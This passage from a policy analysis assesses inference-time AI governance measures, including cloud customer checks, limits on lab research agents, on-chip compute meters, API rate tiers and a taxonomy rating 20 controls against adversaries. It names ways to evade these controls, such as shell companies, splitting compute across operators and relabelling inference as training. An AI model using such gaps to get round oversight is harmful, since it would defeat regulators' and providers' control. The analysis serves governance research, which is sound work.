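The provider could not learn from any amount of traffic data which model was running, whose weights it had, or whether the agents were studying AI or processing insurance claims. Nor could it learn whether a training run used answers copied from Claude. Heim and colleagues say that providers cannot check such details without direct access to code or data. A partial alternative is confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip signs a statement about the program it ran and reveals nothing else. Nvidia's H100 has the necessary hardware, but when they wrote, nobody had fully validated these methods for checking AI workloads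 in production. In practice, the provider would learn most by asking the customer and checking the answer against the signals it could observe.

### Limits on inference and agents inside a laboratory

If research agents can speed up development of the next model, a government might want to limit how many a laboratory runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Act covers models that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out what the Act's duties mean for inference. A regulator would first have to choose what to count, and would then rely mainly on the laboratory's own logs to count it.

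A limit on the number of agents would be the easiest to state, but agents are the hardest unit to count because one agent can start others. A laboratory that reached its limit could also run each agent faster or give it longer tasks. A limit on tokens would cover both, but it would favour larger models, which use more compute for each token. A limit on inference compute would be harder to avoid, but the regulator would have to decide whether it covered the attempts generated in reinforcement learning. If it did not, a laboratory could save its agents' work as training examples and call the whole activity training.

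Outsiders would struggle to check any of these limits. Anthropic's agents probably use only a small part of its compute, so doubling their number would not stand out from ordinary changes in a data centre's power use. A limit on agents would also not stop the lab from running experiments.

A limit on all the chips a laboratory assigns to research would cover both agents and experiments. An inspector would then have to confirm that the remaining chips were serving customers. Network traffic would help, since serving customers sends replies to many outside addresses. A laboratory could still route its agents' requests through the public service, so the inspector would also need account records.

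### Hardware that meters or restricts use

All of these counts depend on records that a provider or laboratory keeps about itself, but chips could keep the records instead. Ansari describes a design with up to 10,000 small security circuits spread across each chip. Each circuit would hold an allowance of computation that runs down with use, and would check for a valid licence before letting the chip continue. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up about half a per cent of an H100.

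Another design would place a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, where it would inspect everything passing in and out of the AI chip. This would be easier to protect, but it would create a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The cheapest approach would reuse the counters that H100s already have for operations, memory accesses and power. Ansari considers it the weakest against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia made these counters for debugging and software can access them.

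Metering would work in a buyer's own data centre, which no cloud company can observe. But a count of operations would not show what they were for, and it would limit training more than serving. At the utilisation rates in the earlier example, an allowance that ran out after 90 days of training would last 360 days of serving. A meter that also counted memory reads would narrow the difference.

The schedule is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a system and another four years to get it into enough data centres. Chips from makers outside the scheme, such as Huawei, would stay unmetered, and so would chips already installed, unless their counters could be adapted.

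### Tiered API access

API providers already count every request and token for billing. They could use the same systems to reserve the strongest models or the highest usage limits for customers who have passed a check.

Existing tiers mostly reflect what a customer pays. Ansari reports that Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, while its highest published tier allows 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens. Google's cloud service comes closer to tiers based on capability. Google requires customers to accept extra terms before using designated models, including Claude Mythos and Fable, and keeps their prompts and answers for 60 days.

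Rate limits do little against a customer with many accounts. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, and an account on the lowest tier could send that many short requests in 14 minutes. To limit such a customer's total use, the provider would have to establish that one customer was behind the accounts, so rate-limit tiers depend on identity checks. Rate limits also do nothing about open-weight models that people run themselves.

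### The September 2026 taxonomy

Ansari's September paper, *Beyond Training: A Feasibility Taxonomy for Inference-Time AI Governance*, sorts 20 measures by purpose. Monitoring measures record what a model's users and operators are doing, verification measures give others a reason to trust those records, and enforcement measures restrict use. To rate how ready each measure was, Ansari used the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon, as it stood in May 2026.

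| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Tokens per request; reasoning and cached tokens; region that served a request; account identity and request logs | Signed tool calls; reports of capability tests; logs of retrieved sources; visible reasoning | Access by licence or tier; output filters; limits by jurisdiction; rate limits; permissions for agents' actions; isolated environments for tools; suspension and shutdown |
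| In 2 to 3 years | Classifying requests by which parts of a mixture-of-experts model they use | Proof from secure hardware of which model ran | None |
| In 5 to 10 years | None | Mathematical proofs of a model's computation; a certificate for each answer | None |
| Speculative | Power and cost per request | None | None |

So 15 of the 20 are deployable now, but only in the sense that a major provider already uses the underlying technology in its products. A regulator could demand token counts now because companies bill by them, but it would have no independent proof that the counts were right. By the same standard, *Beyond Training* rates account identity as deployable, whereas Ansari's earlier paper puts full customer checks by cloud companies in the near-term group. Reports of capability tests also count as deployable, even though the developer writes them and nobody else has to confirm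 them.

Ansari then asked how well each measure would hold up against someone trying to defeat it. The matrix covers developers, deployers (who run the model), users and people who retrain it, at three levels of skill and resources. Ansari rated 13 of the 20 measures adequate against an unsophisticated user. None was adequate against a state running a model on its own machines, and only secure-hardware proofs, signed tool calls and rate limits were partly effective. Someone who retrains a model can remove safeguards built into its weights, but filters and account limits that the provider runs separately can remain in place.

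This result matters more for policy than the count of 15. The measures that are ready rely on an honest provider and can help it control its customers. A government would need the verification measures that are still years away if it distrusted the provider itself, which could be a foreign state or a laboratory hiding its agents.

Which measures are useful also depends on who applies them. Ansari identifies ten that a cloud platform could use as main controls, compared with seven for a national government, five for a group of countries acting by treaty and one for companies regulating themselves. Platforms can use the most because every request passes through their systems. A treaty would rely more on proofs that its members could check across borders.

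Ansari also argues that some measures would work about equally well at the training or inference stage if two conditions hold. The activity being governed must mainly take place at the stage where the measure applies, and there must be a limit on how far inference compute can replace training compute. The earlier experiments suggest that the second condition holds for most tasks but may fail for those with easily checked answers. The first seems harder to meet for a popular model, because one company may train it once and many others may serve it for years. A check on who trained the model would reveal little about the companies serving it.

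The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater reviewed seven of the 20 readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five. Nobody else checked the ratings of resistance to different adversaries. Company documents were searched for keywords rather than read in full. The taxonomy is best used as an inventory of what providers already have, and its scores for resistance to attack are provisional.

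### Privacy, lost customers and evasion

Heim and Egan answer the privacy objection by limiting providers to information they already need for billing, such as chip types, chip-hours and network layout. This works for customer checks and caps, but less well if a regulator wants to know what a customer's agents are doing, because that requires access to the data. Ansari regards government monitoring of individual API requests as closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. A law could give regulators only the totals for each account and leave the content with the provider, but regulators would then depend on the provider to notice dangerous use.

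A strict provider may also lose customers to one that asks fewer questions. Heim and Egan reply that few customers would reach a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars could afford the checks. In banking, where such checks apply to every customer, they cost an estimated $56.7 billion in the United States and Canada in 2022. But this reply weakens as the threshold falls. At the price Heim and Egan assume, $5 per chip-hour, the customer with 500 H100s would pay $5.4 million, about a sixty-fifth of the cost of their threshold run. Covering such customers would affect many more businesses. Heim and Egan also want other countries to adopt the same checks, and note that the United States could withhold chips from those that refuse.

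A customer could stay below reporting limits by splitting its computing among several operators, as money launderers do with large payments. To detect this, Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. Five operators that each rent 700 H100s to the same developer could then see that it has 3,500. The method fails if the developer uses five shell companies and nobody identifies their owner. The problem is worse for serving than for training because serving is easier to split, and Ansari adds that networks such as Petals can divide even a single request among machines in different places.

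Ordinary users could suffer from a mistake at any of these points. A cloud company can close an account, but Heim and colleagues say it cannot yet single out one model running on the customer's chips without seeing the code or data. If the customer with 500 H100s serves a hospital and a fraudster, closing its account cuts off both. Heim and colleagues suggest milder steps, such as asking for an explanation or reducing the customer's chips during an investigation. An API provider can block only the fraudster, but its filters make mistakes. Ansari points out that when a cloud platform adds its own controls to someone else's model, the business using the model can neither adjust them nor appeal. A high threshold exempts most people from customer checks, but anyone who uses an API is subject to its filters, so a right of appeal would matter most there.
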